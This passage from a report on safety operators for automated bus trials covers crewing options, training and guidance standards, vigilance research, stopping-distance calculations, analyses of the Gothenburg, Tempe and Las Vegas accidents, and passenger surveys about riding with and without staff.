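By the second service, most of the Didcot operators felt they no longer needed a colleague aboard, provided they had frequent breaks and changes of crew. First Bus agreed to let them choose whether to work alone or in pairs. On Wolmar's figure of about £75,000 for one driver, a pair would cost about £150,000.

| Crew | Where | Staff cost | What it protects | Main weakness |
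|---|---|---|---|---|
| One safety operator | American shuttle pilot | One driver | An immediate human backup | Nobody else can help passengers or relieve the operator |
| Two drivers taking turns | Didcot | Two drivers | Rest, and a second trained observer | Needs twice as many drivers |
| Safety operator and host | CAVForth, Scotland | A driver and a host | The operator's attention, and help for passengers on the move | A host who cannot drive cannot relieve the operator |
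| Safety operator and engineer | Early testing | A driver and an engineer | The operator need not take notes or study system data | The engineer is not there for passengers |

The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium recommends at least two people during early testing, with clearly divided duties. The second person watches the system and takes notes, and either may speak up about a danger. The Department for Transport asks organisers to consider a backup driver, partly to prevent fatigue. Neither arrangement gives passengers a dedicated member of staff, so a company testing an immature system on a busy route might reasonably want three people aboard. At Didcot, an engineer often joined the two drivers, making three.

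CAVForth used a driver and a host on a much larger service. From May 2023, its five single-deckers ran 14 miles between a park-and-ride site in Fife and Edinburgh Park, crossing the Forth Road Bridge. They could travel at up to 50 mph and switched between automated and manual driving on each trip. A safety driver stayed in the driving seat while a "bus captain" helped people to board, buy tickets and find information, according to BBC News' *'World first' driverless bus service to be dropped*. The Courier's *Stagecoach ends world first driverless Fife bus service* refers instead to "up to two drivers", so it is unclear whether the captain could relieve the safety driver.

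Having a qualified driver aboard also allowed the service to continue in December 2023, when the automated driving system was out of use for an upgrade. The drivers ran the buses manually, which a host could not have done.

The bus company Stagecoach ended the service on 14 February 2025. It had announced the decision two months earlier, blaming low passenger numbers (Halford, 2024, *CAVForth autonomous bus service to end due to low patronage*). But Stagecoach's innovation manager said in The Courier's *Fife driverless bus service ends* that the company had always planned to stop in early 2025, in line with the project's funding, and had chosen the route before the pandemic changed commuting. These accounts are compatible if the funding set the end date and the lack of passengers removed the case for an extension, which is roughly how routeone's *Cambridge driverless bus trial seeks operator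 after Stagecoach exit* describes it.

None of these accounts blames the crew or the driving system. But two wages per bus are hard to justify on a route that few people use. The whole project cost £6.1 million, mostly funded by the government, according to Electronic Specifier's *Driverless bus service to end due to low passenger numbers*. Stonham (2025), in *Blow for autonomous bus plans as Stagecoach pulls out of trials*, reported that Stagecoach withdrew from all its automated vehicle projects in March 2025 to concentrate on ordinary buses. This left the Cambridge trial needing a new operator.

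### What the written guidance asks for

Most written guidance on safety operators comes from vehicle testing. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium gives the most concrete advice, which gained influence when SAE International (2020) incorporated it into J3018, a document on road-testing prototype vehicles. SAE also upgraded J3018 from an information report to a recommended practice, but it is still voluntary.

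The table compares the consortium's advice and the British trialling code with what happened at Didcot. The code entries come from the November 2023 text, so anyone planning a trial should check them against the Department for Transport's June 2026 update.

| Subject | Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium | Department for Transport, 2023 text | Didcot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Three years' driving experience; no recent serious violations; driving test, drug test, criminal record check and interviews | The right licence; preferably several years' experience; no driving history that suggests a risk | Working bus drivers, chosen on experience, collisions, complaints and attitude |
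| Training | Classroom, closed course and supervised road driving, with exams before public roads | Knowledge of the system's limits, preferably with long practice off public roads; special attention to changes of control | Airfield, classroom and route, with no formal exam |
| Hours | A 15-minute break every two hours as a baseline; a written daily maximum | The company sets its own limits and consults the rules on drivers' hours | Stints of one or two hours within a shared shift of eleven and a half hours |
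| Authority to stop | Operators take control when needed, take extra breaks and report concerns | Operators must be able to override the system at all times | Operators take control if in doubt |

The Didcot training did not fully follow the consortium's guidance, although Flower and colleagues, who did not check every detail, think it did. The consortium says that nobody should supervise a vehicle on public roads without first passing a written test and a closed-course assessment, but Didcot had no formal exams. The consortium also wants trainers to create faults on a closed course, so that operators learn to recognise a failing system and take over from it. The Didcot trainer did not describe any such exercise. First Bus could reasonably shorten the basic driving lessons because it was working with experienced professionals on a simple route. They still needed practice with faults, since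 ordinary bus driving does not teach drivers how an automated driving system fails.

On attitude, First Bus wanted people who felt positive about the trial, while the consortium wants people who are interested in technology but expect it to fail. The consortium's approach seems safer because the operator's job is to notice when the bus makes a mistake, although an enthusiast may be pleasant to train and good with passengers.

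The consortium admits that little definitive research exists on how long a test driver should work. It takes its examples from other transport jobs, such as the American limit of 10 hours' driving for drivers carrying passengers. It advises companies to adjust breaks to the difficulty of the route and the maturity of the system, and warns that operators must stay vigilant for longer as failures become rarer. It also recommends cameras or other equipment to monitor whether the operator is watching the road.

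BSI's *Safety operators in automated vehicle testing and trialling* is better suited to buses, because its training topics include the safety and welfare of passengers. They also include handover points and "abort criteria", the conditions under which the operator should end a run. Agreeing on these criteria beforehand gives the operator more authority than a general instruction to be careful. If heavy rain is one of them, for example, the operator can end the run without having to argue with a manager about a late bus. The document also covers the monitoring of safety operators, refresher training and records, but BSI does not accredit training courses, so a company that advertises BSI-based training has not necessarily passed any outside inspection.

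Since July 2026, individual drivers have been able to obtain an outside qualification. SAE International's *Automated Driving Fallback Test Driver Skill Certification* (2026) sets out different skill levels and exams given by certified examiners. The certificate would help a bus company compare applicants, but it concerns test driving, so the company would still have to teach operators its route, its bus and how to care for its passengers.

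### A checklist for judging a training programme

- How long did each trainee personally supervise the bus before carrying passengers? Ask for the time per person, because a group total can sound impressive.
- Did trainees deal with unexpected faults on a closed course or in a simulator?
- What would make a trainee fail, and has anyone failed?
- Do the operators agree on what the bus cannot do? Ask several of them separately whether it can read a traffic light or pass a parked van.
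- Does every operator know who is responsible while the system is driving?
- Who looks after passengers while the bus is moving? If it is the safety operator, find out whether the training included doing both jobs at once.
- How did the company decide on the length of a stint? Drivers' preferences are not enough, and an operator should be able to ask for relief early.
- Which conditions end a run, and can the operator cancel it without a manager's permission?
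- Who tells operators about a software update, and when does an update require new training?
- Does the log separate takeovers for safety from those for comfort or punctuality?
- Does the company measure operators' attention and reactions in service, or does it only ask them how they are doing?

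## Keeping the safety operator able to intervene, and what accidents show

Research on this kind of work shows that people are bad at watching for something that hardly ever happens, although the Didcot operators thought they stayed alert. A safety operator also has to recognise that the bus is about to make a mistake, know which control will stop it, and use that control within a second or two. Accidents have exposed weaknesses at each of these points, including some accidents in which the operator was looking at the road.

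### Why watching a reliable system is hard

The psychologist Norman Mackworth ran the classic experiment on this problem after radar operators in the Second World War had trouble spotting rare signals. *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948) describes how people watched a pointer that moved one step round a blank dial every second. They had to press a key whenever it jumped two steps, which happened twelve times in each half-hour. They missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half-hour and about 26% in the second, a decline researchers call the vigilance decrement.

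A street is more interesting to watch than a blank dial, which should help a bus operator stay alert. But Mackworth's participants had 24 events an hour to detect, while one Didcot operator reported at most about three an hour that the bus could not handle by itself. As the software improves, such events could come days or weeks apart.

Automation complacency comes from experience with the machine, whereas vigilance falls because the task is monotonous. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh demonstrated this complacency in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993). Their participants used a simple desktop flight simulator, steering and managing fuel by hand while an automated system monitored the engine gauges for faults and sometimes missed one. The automation's reliability stayed constant for some participants and alternated between high and low every ten minutes for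 others. Participants with the constant system noticed about a third of its failures, compared with 82% for those with the alternating one, and the difference appeared after about 20 minutes.

The group that had other tasks besides watching the gauges missed most of the failures, while a second group that only watched the gauges caught nearly all of them. The participants were not professional drivers, and watching gauges is different from watching for pedestrians, but a safety operator who also answers questions and checks seat belts is in much the same position as the first group. This is a good argument for putting a host on a busy bus to handle those tasks.

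Looking at the road isn't enough either. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor and colleagues (2018) had ordinary motorists supervise a car on a test track while it drove almost perfectly for 30 minutes. Then the vehicle in front swerved away, revealing a stationary car or a large rubbish bag. In the tests that examined this most closely, 21 of 76 drivers hit the object while looking straight at it, apparently because they expected the car to deal with it. They had received reminders to watch the road, and some had explicit instructions about what the car could not do. Professional bus drivers might do better, but a company that checks attention by tracking where its operators look may not learn whether they are ready to intervene.

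Another problem is mode confusion, a mistake about who is driving or what the vehicle will do in its current mode. An operator who touches the brake may believe this has ended automated driving when the system is still setting the speed. Someone driving manually may count on emergency braking that only works in automated mode. Buses differ in both respects, so an operator who moves between two types has to relearn what each pedal does.

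Skills also fade, though thinking skills may fade more than manual ones. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner et al., 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. Most could still fly well by hand, but the pilots had more trouble with mental tasks, such as tracking their position without the map display or working out which instrument had failed. If bus drivers are similar, an operator who has supervised for a year will still steer well but may be slower to notice that a cyclist is about to pull out. Regular manual driving on the same route would maintain both skills.

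### What a second is worth

An operator who notices a hazard late has less road in which to stop. If a bus travels at speed *v*, and the operator takes *t* seconds to react and then brakes at a steady rate *a*, the stopping distance is *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*). The first term is the distance the bus covers before braking starts, and the second is the distance it covers while braking.

At 40 km/h, a bus moves 11.1 metres every second. If the operator takes two seconds to react, the bus travels 22 metres before braking begins. Braking at 3 m/s² takes another 21 metres, so the bus needs about 43 metres to stop. At 25 km/h, it travels 14 metres during the reaction and 8 metres while braking, for a total of 22. The table adds a slower reaction, harder braking, and a speed close to the maximum of the CAVForth buses in Scotland.

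| Speed | Reaction 2 s, braking 3 m/s² | Reaction 4 s, braking 3 m/s² | Reaction 2 s, braking 6 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 km/h | 22 m | 36 m | 18 m |
| 40 km/h | 43 m | 65 m | 33 m |
| 80 km/h | 127 m | 171 m | 86 m |

At the two lower speeds, a two-second delay adds more than twice as much stopping distance as doubling the braking force removes. At 80 km/h the two amounts are almost equal, because braking distance rises with the square of the speed. An attentive operator therefore shortens a city bus's stopping distance more than stronger brakes would.

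Two seconds is a fair assumption for someone who is watching the road with a foot near the brake, but it is optimistic for anyone else. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton asked 26 drivers in a simulator to take back control in their own time. The typical driver took about 4.6 seconds, or 6.1 if they had been reading, and the slowest took more than 25. The drivers had no reason to hurry because nothing dangerous was happening, but they did have an alert to prompt them. An operator usually gets no alert when the bus fails to detect a pedestrian.

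Harder braking also endangers standing passengers. When the bus slows, friction at the floor slows their feet, but their upper bodies keep moving forward. If a standing person's centre of gravity is a metre above the floor and their toes are 12 centimetres in front of it, they will begin to topple when the bus brakes at about 1.2 m/s², unless they take a step or hold on to something. A wide stance helps. At 3 m/s², slowing a 70-kilogram person along with the bus takes a force of 210 newtons, about the weight of 21 kilograms, and some of that force has to come through the arm holding the pole. At 6 m/s² the force doubles, and many people will lose their grip.

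An operator on a full bus may therefore have to choose between a possible collision and almost certain passenger falls. The best way to avoid this choice is to slow down gently before an emergency develops. Several Didcot operators did this where they knew the bus braked harshly.

### Gothenburg, 25 May 2026

In Gothenburg, Sweden, a tram ran into the back of an automated bus about an hour after the bus began carrying passengers. The bus, a Karsan e-ATAK with a driving system made by Adastec, had been driving around the city without passengers since March. The bus company Vy ran it as line 169 for Västtrafik, the regional transport authority. magyarbusz.info's *Swedish Transport Authority Halts Gothenburg Autonomous Bus Project* (2026), which relays the Swedish trade magazine Bussmagasinet, describes a temporary route of 2.6 kilometres that took 12 to 15 minutes. The organisers had moved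 the trial there because traffic on the original route was too complex for the driving system.

Vy's internal investigation gives the most detailed account. Transportstyrelsen, the Swedish transport agency, released it on 26 November 2026 under case number TSV 2024-11604, and a register of robot incidents summarises it in The Machine Record's *A tram ran into the back of Vy's autonomous bus in Gothenburg*. The events on Aschebergsgatan took only a few seconds:

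1. The bus was driving down the street in automated mode when an amphibious tour bus came towards it.
2. The safety driver pressed the brake lightly to reduce speed.
3. The tour bus passed close to the centre line. The automated driving system then braked sharply, bringing the bus from 27 km/h to a standstill in 2.84 seconds.
4. A tram about 12 metres behind, travelling at 28 km/h, could not stop. It hit the bus at about 22 km/h.

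A host from the research institute RISE, who was also aboard, remembered hearing glass shatter. Nobody was seriously hurt, though some passengers went to emergency care to be checked. Västtrafik's spokesman also said on the day that the bus braked and the tram hit it from behind, according to RTÉ's *Self-driving bus in Sweden crashes with tram on first day*.

The tram had little room to stop. The bus stopped from 27 km/h in 2.84 seconds, which means it braked at about 2.6 m/s² on average and travelled some 11 metres. That is only a little more than the 2.4 m/s² that EU rules generally allow for vehicles with standing passengers, although the peak may have been higher. Those 11 metres plus the 12-metre gap gave the tram about 23 metres to stop. A tram driver who reacts in two seconds and brakes at 3 m/s² needs almost 26. The reported impact speed is about what we would expect if the tram began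 braking a little over two seconds after the bus did, which is not an unusually slow reaction.

Karsan said that the driving system had "functioned as designed" and that the tram had followed too closely, according to Sustainable Bus' *Karsan autonomous bus involved in Gothenburg tram collision*. Vy agreed that the tram had probably not kept enough distance, but added that the hard braking may have disrupted traffic. These positions are compatible. The tram driver took a risk by following only a second and a half behind the bus. But a tram cannot steer around a bus that stops without an obvious reason, so a system designed to stop that way may be poorly suited to a street with tram tracks.

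Vy's investigation also criticised the supervision. The company had foreseen this kind of traffic situation in its risk assessments, and one of its main safeguards was the safety driver taking control. According to magyarbusz.info, the investigation found that the driver did not take control.

The driver could probably have prevented the collision, but only by acting before the system braked. If the driver had taken full control as the tour bus approached and braked at a gentler 1.5 m/s², the bus would have needed about 19 metres to stop, leaving the tram 31 metres instead of 23. With the same two-second reaction and 3 m/s² of braking, the tram would have stopped about five metres short. A driver who judged that the tour bus would get past might not have stopped at all. Once the automatic braking began, however, the driver had less than three seconds to notice the tram, decide that the braking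 was a mistake and override it by accelerating towards an oncoming vehicle. Companies should not rely on drivers to do this, because few people would.

The driver's light press on the brake matters more here than the question of fault. It suggests that the driver was watching and had seen the tour bus. Operators on the Didcot bus usually took control with the brake pedal, but in Gothenburg the system could evidently still brake by itself after the driver had touched the pedal. It is unclear from the published summary whether the driver knew this or meant to take over. The lesson is about mode confusion and training if the driver thought a light press was enough to take over, but about judging when to step in if the driver was happy for the system to continue.

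Transportstyrelsen had withdrawn the test permit by early July, according to Ålandstidningen's *Självkörande buss krockade* (2026), which cites Göteborgs-Posten. The accident was only one reason. During the approval process, the agency had already found weaknesses in how the bus behaved in certain traffic situations and in how well the safety driver could intervene. Vy and its partners had made changes, but after the collision the agency concluded that these had not removed the risk. Västtrafik has since dropped the city-centre part of the project and hopes to continue in another form. Its project leader said that traffic in central Gothenburg was too complex for today's technology, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Göteborg gir opp selvkjørende buss*.

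*Gothenburg's self-driving bus trammed on day one* (Speed, 2026) reports that the back of the bus carried the warning "Keep your distance! The bus can brake sharply!", so the organisers had clearly expected sudden stops. Such a sign transfers part of the risk to whoever is behind, and it works only if they read it and can act on it. Uber's test cars had a similar problem. Between September 2016 and March 2018, they were involved in 37 crashes and incidents while in automated mode, and in 25 of these another vehicle hit the test car from behind. Without a comparison with ordinary cars on the same roads, these figures do not prove that automated cars are hit more often, but trial organisers should still plan for rear-end crashes.

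### Tempe, 2018: an operator who was not watching

The Uber figures come from the investigation of a much worse accident. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in automated mode killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

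The car was travelling at about 45 mph (72 km/h). Its driving system detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian, because its designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk. It classified her in turn as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. With each change, it discarded its record of her earlier movements, so it could not predict that she would enter the car's path.

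The system recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. By then, avoiding her would have required harder braking than Uber allowed the system to use. It was designed to wait one second so that the operator could act, and then to slow the car gently if a crash was still unavoidable. It sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before impact, when the car was less than four metres away. The operator began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact and braked after it.

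A camera inside the car recorded where the operator was looking. During 31.5 minutes of driving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her mobile phone. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. Her final look down began six seconds before impact and lasted five seconds, during which the car travelled about 100 metres.

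On the first lap of the route, about 23 minutes before the crash, the operator had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the stretch of road where the crash later happened. Nothing happened that time, and complacency develops when a dangerous habit has no consequences for a long time. She had completed the route 73 times in automated mode, and Uber's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times.

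The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the pedestrian or reduce the force of the impact. The system first detected the pedestrian when the car was more than 100 metres away, and a driver at the car's speed can stop in about 70 metres, assuming a two-second reaction and firm car braking of 7 m/s². In the car's video, the pedestrian becomes visible only two seconds before impact, but investigators who visited the site at the same hour found that people could see considerably further than the video suggests.

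The investigators named the operator's distraction as the probable cause, and said that Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency had contributed. It is hard to blame the operator alone. She had completed three weeks of training, far more than the Didcot drivers received, and had won an award for her performance a few months before the crash. Investigators ruled out fatigue. Uber had a camera pointing at her but no effective way of using it to stop what she was doing.

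Uber had also removed two protections. Less than five months earlier, it had reduced the crew from two people to one, while Cruise, a competitor, still used two, as Fortune (2019) reported. Uber also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking whenever its own system was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the pedestrian's movements with its own system switched on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The pedestrian might well have survived, even with an inattentive operator, if Volvo's system had been on.

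### Las Vegas, 2017: controls in a cupboard

The attendant in the Las Vegas collision of 8 November 2017 was paying attention but could not reach the controls. It was the Navya shuttle's first day of carrying the public. The shuttle had no steering wheel or pedals, so the attendant needed a hand-held controller to drive it manually. Keolis, the operating company, kept the controller in an enclosed space at one end of the passenger compartment.

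NTSB's *Low-Speed Collision Between Truck-Tractor and Autonomous Shuttle* (2019) describes what happened when a delivery truck reversed towards an alley ahead of the shuttle. The shuttle detected the truck at 45 metres, began to slow at 30 metres and stopped about three metres away, as designed. The attendant pressed an emergency stop button just before the shuttle came to rest. He and the passengers waved at the truck, and he hit the window with his palm, but the truck kept moving. Its front tyre struck the shuttle eleven seconds after the shuttle had stopped, and nobody was hurt.

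The attendant told investigators that he had thought about switching to manual mode but had very little time. Eleven seconds is several times longer than most takeovers need, but it is a short time to open a compartment, take out a controller and reverse a shuttle full of people. The controller also operated the horn, which would have been quicker than reversing and would probably have alerted the truck driver. If the attendant had already been holding the controller, he might have prevented the collision.

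Keolis had told the federal regulator that trained staff would always be in a position to take control if needed. But under company policy, manual mode was not for emergencies, and the attendant had learned this. The NTSB found that the truck driver caused the collision by reversing and expecting the shuttle to leave enough room. It also found that the attendant's inability to take manual control contributed. Keolis then required attendants to take out the controller at the start of each trip and keep it available.

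The accident also shows that stopping is not always safe. The only control the attendant could reach was the emergency button, which could only stop the shuttle, and the shuttle was already stopping. A similar collision occurred at Lindholmen in Gothenburg in 2021, when a pickup backed out of a parking space into a Navya shuttle. The safety driver stopped the shuttle manually, but the pickup's tow hook still dented the shuttle's body, according to The Machine Record's *A reversing pickup hit Keolis's Navya autonomous shuttle*. When another vehicle is moving towards the bus, an operator may need to sound the horn or drive away.

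### Columbus and Whitby

In February 2020, an EasyMile shuttle travelling at about 7 mph (11 km/h) in Columbus, Ohio, made an emergency stop. There was no collision, but a passenger slid off a seat onto the floor and suffered minor injuries. The US regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, suspended passenger services on EasyMile's shuttles across the country until the company improved passenger protection with measures including seat belts.

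The operator aboard could not have prevented this by reacting faster. At 7 mph, hard braking is over in about a second, and the passenger is already falling by the time a person notices it. The injury in the American shuttle pilot for older and disabled people was similar, but that passenger was standing. In both cases, staff could have helped only by making sure everybody was seated and belted before the bus moved off.

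The most serious of the bus and shuttle accidents happened in Whitby, Ontario, on 16 December 2021, when a small automated shuttle left the road and hit a tree, critically injuring the attendant, the only person aboard. Police determined that the shuttle was in manual mode, which they said disabled many of its safety features. The car in Tempe, by contrast, lost its emergency braking when it entered automated mode. In both vehicles, changing mode removed a protection, and a person who did not know which one would be in more danger than they realised.

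The attendant was driving the Whitby shuttle manually when it crashed, but that alone does not explain why it left the road or show that the attendant could have prevented the crash. The crash is still a reason to treat manual driving as part of the risk of an automated service, because such services need manual driving for detours, depots and failures. A company that counts only accidents in automated mode would leave this crash out.

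### Which countermeasures would have helped

Companies often promise several measures to keep operators able to intervene. The table gives a judgement of how far each would have helped in four of these accidents. It leaves out the Whitby accident because too little is known about its cause.

| Measure | Tempe | Las Vegas | Gothenburg | Columbus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter turns | Unlikely | No | No | No |
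| A second trained person | Probably | Perhaps, by fetching the controller | Perhaps, by watching the tram | No |
| Live attention monitoring | Probably | No | Unlikely | No |
| Controls within reach | Already there | Probably | Already there | No |
| Lower speed | Probably, or a less severe impact | No, the shuttle had stopped | Perhaps | Perhaps a gentler fall |
| Seats and belts for everyone | No | No | Less risk of injury | Probably |

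**Shorter turns** are sensible protection against fatigue, and Mackworth's results suggest that even two hours is long for pure monitoring. But the Tempe operator had been on the road for less than 40 minutes and was looking down from the beginning, and the Gothenburg collision happened in the first hours of the service. Cutting turns from two hours to one may therefore not be enough to prevent accidents like these.

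A second trained person in the passenger seat could have told the Tempe operator to put the phone away, and few people would have used it so much in front of a colleague. The benefit depends on what the second person is doing. The RISE host in Gothenburg did not prevent the collision, and there is no reason to think preventing it was part of the host's job. Each person can also assume the other is watching. If a company uses a pair for safety, it should give the second person something specific to watch, such as traffic behind the bus, and the authority to call for a takeover.

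A camera that monitors the operator's attention can help prevent a crash only if it triggers an alert within a few seconds and a supervisor follows up on repeated alerts the same day. A camera that only records helps investigators afterwards, and a phone ban with no checks is weaker still. Reminders in the test-track experiment kept drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, so attention alerts work against the kind of inattention seen in Tempe. They do much less when a driver watches a hazard develop and expects the vehicle to handle it.

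Practice with failures is a better remedy for that. In the flight simulator study, people monitored far better when the automation's reliability varied. A bus company can't make its software unreliable on public roads to keep operators alert, but it can give them unexpected faults on a closed course or in a simulator every few months and measure how quickly they respond. It can also have them drive part of the route manually on each shift.

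**Reachable controls** are the cheapest measure, and after Las Vegas there is no excuse for omitting them. The operator should be able to brake, steer and sound the horn from the normal working position without opening or unfolding anything. A company can check this in a few minutes by timing an operator doing each on command. The same test should establish what light and firm presses on the brake do, and how the operator can tell that the system has given up control. Gothenburg suggests that a driving seat and pedals don't make these things clear by themselves.

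Vy's risk assessment rightly called for the driver to take over in "critical" situations, but this leaves the driver to decide, in traffic, whether a situation is critical yet. A rule that specifies where and when to take over early is easier to follow and to check. On a street with tram tracks, the company could require manual driving whenever a large vehicle is approaching near the centre line and a tram is close behind. If drivers would have to take over on most trips, the route is probably outside what the system can safely do, and the company should choose another, as Västtrafik had already done once.

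Every safeguard of this kind also needs evidence that operators apply it. Takeover records from the weeks without passengers would show how often the Gothenburg drivers took control when a large vehicle approached. An earlier incident might have prompted such a check. In October 2025, a test drive with the line 169 bus ended in a damage claim, and Vy asked Adastec whether it would be safe to continue once the mounting for a lidar sensor had been replaced, according to The Machine Record's *An incident with Vy's autonomous bus on Underåsgatan in Gothenburg*. The released copy of Vy's report does not include an answer or describe the incident or what the safety driver did.

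**Lowering the speed** from 40 to 25 km/h halves the stopping distance and removes about 60% of the energy of an impact. It helps most against the accident people fear most, in which the bus hits someone in front of it. It also compensates for slower reactions, since an operator who takes four seconds to react at 25 km/h still stops in a shorter distance than one who takes two seconds at 40. However, a slow bus attracts tailgaters, as the Didcot operators found, and a sudden stop can injure a passenger even at 11 km/h. A slow service therefore still needs gentle braking, and preferably a seat and a belt for every passenger.

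## What surveys say about riding with and without staff

People's willingness to board an automated bus may depend on who else is on it, which matters to a company that wants to replace its safety operator with a host or a control room. Many surveys cover driverless cars and taxis, but very few researchers have asked about the same bus with and without an employee, and their results disagree.

### What to check before using a poll

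To interpret a survey figure, readers need to know who was surveyed, which vehicle the question described and whether it mentioned staff. They also need to know whether the question was about allowing the vehicle, trusting it or riding in it.

In October 2025 the polling company YouGov asked 1,000 British adults about driverless taxis. Only 17% trusted them a great deal or a fair amount, but twice as many (34%) said they would feel comfortable riding in one, most of them only in good weather. The Harris Poll UK's *UK consumers don't fully trust driverless taxis but would still use them* reports a similar pattern. The company calls the difference between what people say they would do and how comfortable they feel the "Autonomous Acceptance Gap". We would expect such a gap from Lee and See's distinction between trust and reliance.

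Driverless vehicles are least popular when surveys offer a human driver as the alternative. With price and convenience equal, 85% of YouGov's respondents would choose a taxi with a human driver and 6% a driverless one. Opinium's *Public attitudes to driverless cars* (2026) found a similar preference among 2,050 UK adults, but 29% of them thought they would probably take a driverless car home after an evening out, so people who prefer a human driver may still travel without one. Bus passengers seldom have this choice, because the alternative to an automated bus is often to walk or drive.

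Results also vary by country. *Mehrheit der Deutschen würde autonome S- und U-Bahnen nutzen* (2024), from Germany's digital industry association Bitkom, reports that about three-quarters of Germans could imagine using an autonomous bus, though it is easy to agree that one "could imagine" something. But the British do seem unusually cautious. In YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars*, they were the most wary of the eight nationalities, with 73% uneasy about driverless cars.

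The table compares these polls with two others. In January 2026, YouGov (2026) asked 5,168 British adults whether to allow fully driverless cars on the roads, and whether they would ride in one if they were legal. In June, YouGov polled 1,053 Londoners for the Greater London Authority (GLA), London's city government, for *Autonomous Vehicles Polling* (2026).

| Poll | Vehicle in the question | What people judged | In favour | Against |
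|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, October 2025, Britain | Driverless taxi | Whether they trust it | 17% | 79% |
| YouGov, January 2026, Britain | Car with no human driver on board | Whether Britain should allow it | 20% | 62% |
| YouGov, January 2026, Britain | Car with no human driver on board | Whether they would ride in it | 23% | 68% |
| Opinium, March 2026, UK | Taxi, driverless or with a human driver | Which they prefer | 8% | 71% |
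| GLA, June 2026, London | Self-driving taxi | Whether they support its use in London | 29% | 42% |
| Bitkom, November 2024, Germany | Autonomous bus | Whether they could imagine using it | 76% | Not given |

Londoners appear much less opposed to the vehicles than the British public as a whole, but the surveys asked different questions. In the GLA's survey, 23% chose "neither support nor oppose". Some of them would probably have opposed the vehicles if the only options had been yes, no and don't know.

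A poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points either way, and for a subgroup of 100 the margin is about 10. A five-point difference between disabled and non-disabled respondents in such a poll, for example, may be due to chance.

None of the British questions in the table is about a bus, or about any member of staff except a driver.

### Trains, buses and the London survey

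YouGov's *How do Londoners feel about self-driving technology* found that most Londoners would be comfortable riding self-driving trains and Tubes, especially with a staff member on board. YouGov's *How do Londoners feel about self-driving cars?* found that most felt uncomfortable about self-driving cars, although they also tended to believe that such cars will one day be as safe as human-driven ones.

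The result for trains gives bus companies some encouragement that a host will win passengers over, but trains run on their own tracks, with no cyclists or parked vans to deal with. Londoners also know the arrangement already, because trains on the Docklands Light Railway have run without a driver in a cab since 1987, with a member of staff aboard. People who say they would be comfortable on such a train may say so because they already ride one to work.

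An older poll for the law firm Kennedys covered buses, taxis and trains in six places, so the modes can be compared. The table shows the share of people who were somewhat or very comfortable with each, as reported in London Loves Business' *Britons lag behind rest of world in support for driverless cars*.

| | Australia | China | Hong Kong | Singapore | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless buses | 25% | 56% | 15% | 32% | 22% | 24% |
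| Driverless taxis | 25% | 55% | 15% | 29% | 23% | 25% |
| Driverless trains | 36% | 59% | 32% | 58% | 31% | 28% |

In every place, more people were comfortable with driverless trains than with driverless buses. The difference was 26 points in Singapore, 9 in the UK and only 3 in China. Familiarity may explain some of this, since Singapore has driverless metro lines. But it can't explain all of it, because Kennedys' *Britons lag behind rest of world in support for driverless cars* calls the low British figure for trains surprising given that the Victoria line has used automation since the 1960s, though many passengers probably don't know this.

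Bitkom's German respondents did not share this preference for trains, as exactly as many could imagine using a self-driving urban train as an autonomous bus. Distance may matter more to them. DLR's *Autonomous rail transport* (2026), a study by Germany's aerospace centre, found that passengers were more in favour of autonomous vehicles in urban transport than on long journeys. If this preference extends beyond rail, it would help autonomous buses gain acceptance.

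Most bus polls don't say whether a "driverless bus" would have staff aboard, so respondents have to guess. Railways have standard terms for this distinction. A train at grade of automation 3 has an attendant but no driver, while a train at grade 4 can run with no staff aboard.

### Why taxi polls cannot stand in for buses

Kennedys' figures for buses and taxis differ by no more than three points everywhere. A taxi poll may therefore be a fair guide to how people react to the words "driverless bus", but not to how they would react to a particular bus service or to having a host on board.

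One reason is that bus passengers travel with strangers. A University of Texas at Austin survey found that about one in four Americans would be comfortable riding alone in an automated vehicle, and about one in six would be comfortable sharing one with people they don't know. A member of staff on a bus can affect passengers' personal security, apart from any role in the driving. A taxi poll can't measure that effect, because someone riding alone has no other passenger to fear.

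Removing the driver also affects taxi passengers differently from bus passengers. Of The Harris Poll UK's respondents, 37% saw fewer awkward or unwanted interactions with drivers as an advantage of driverless taxis. A taxi passenger may spend half an hour in a small car with a talkative driver. Removing the driver from a bus doesn't bring the same relief, because passengers usually exchange a few words with the driver at most.

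The GLA asked Londoners to pick up to three main concerns about driverless taxis. The most common was the vehicle's ability to respond to unexpected situations (48%), followed by the risk of collisions (41%) and technical failure (39%). The absence of a human driver was a main concern for 28%. Some of the other 72% may mind it too, since the options overlap. Someone who worries about how a vehicle will cope in an emergency may well be thinking of what a driver would have done. A poll on buses would have to separate these worries, because a host could help passengers out after a breakdown but could not steer around an obstacle.

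### The same bus, with and without an employee

In the best-known study to compare riding a bus with and without staff, *Transit user perceptions of driverless buses* (2019), Dong, DiScenna and Guerra surveyed transit users in Philadelphia. About two-thirds were willing to ride a driverless bus if a transit employee was on board to monitor it and provide customer service, but only 13% would ride without an employee.

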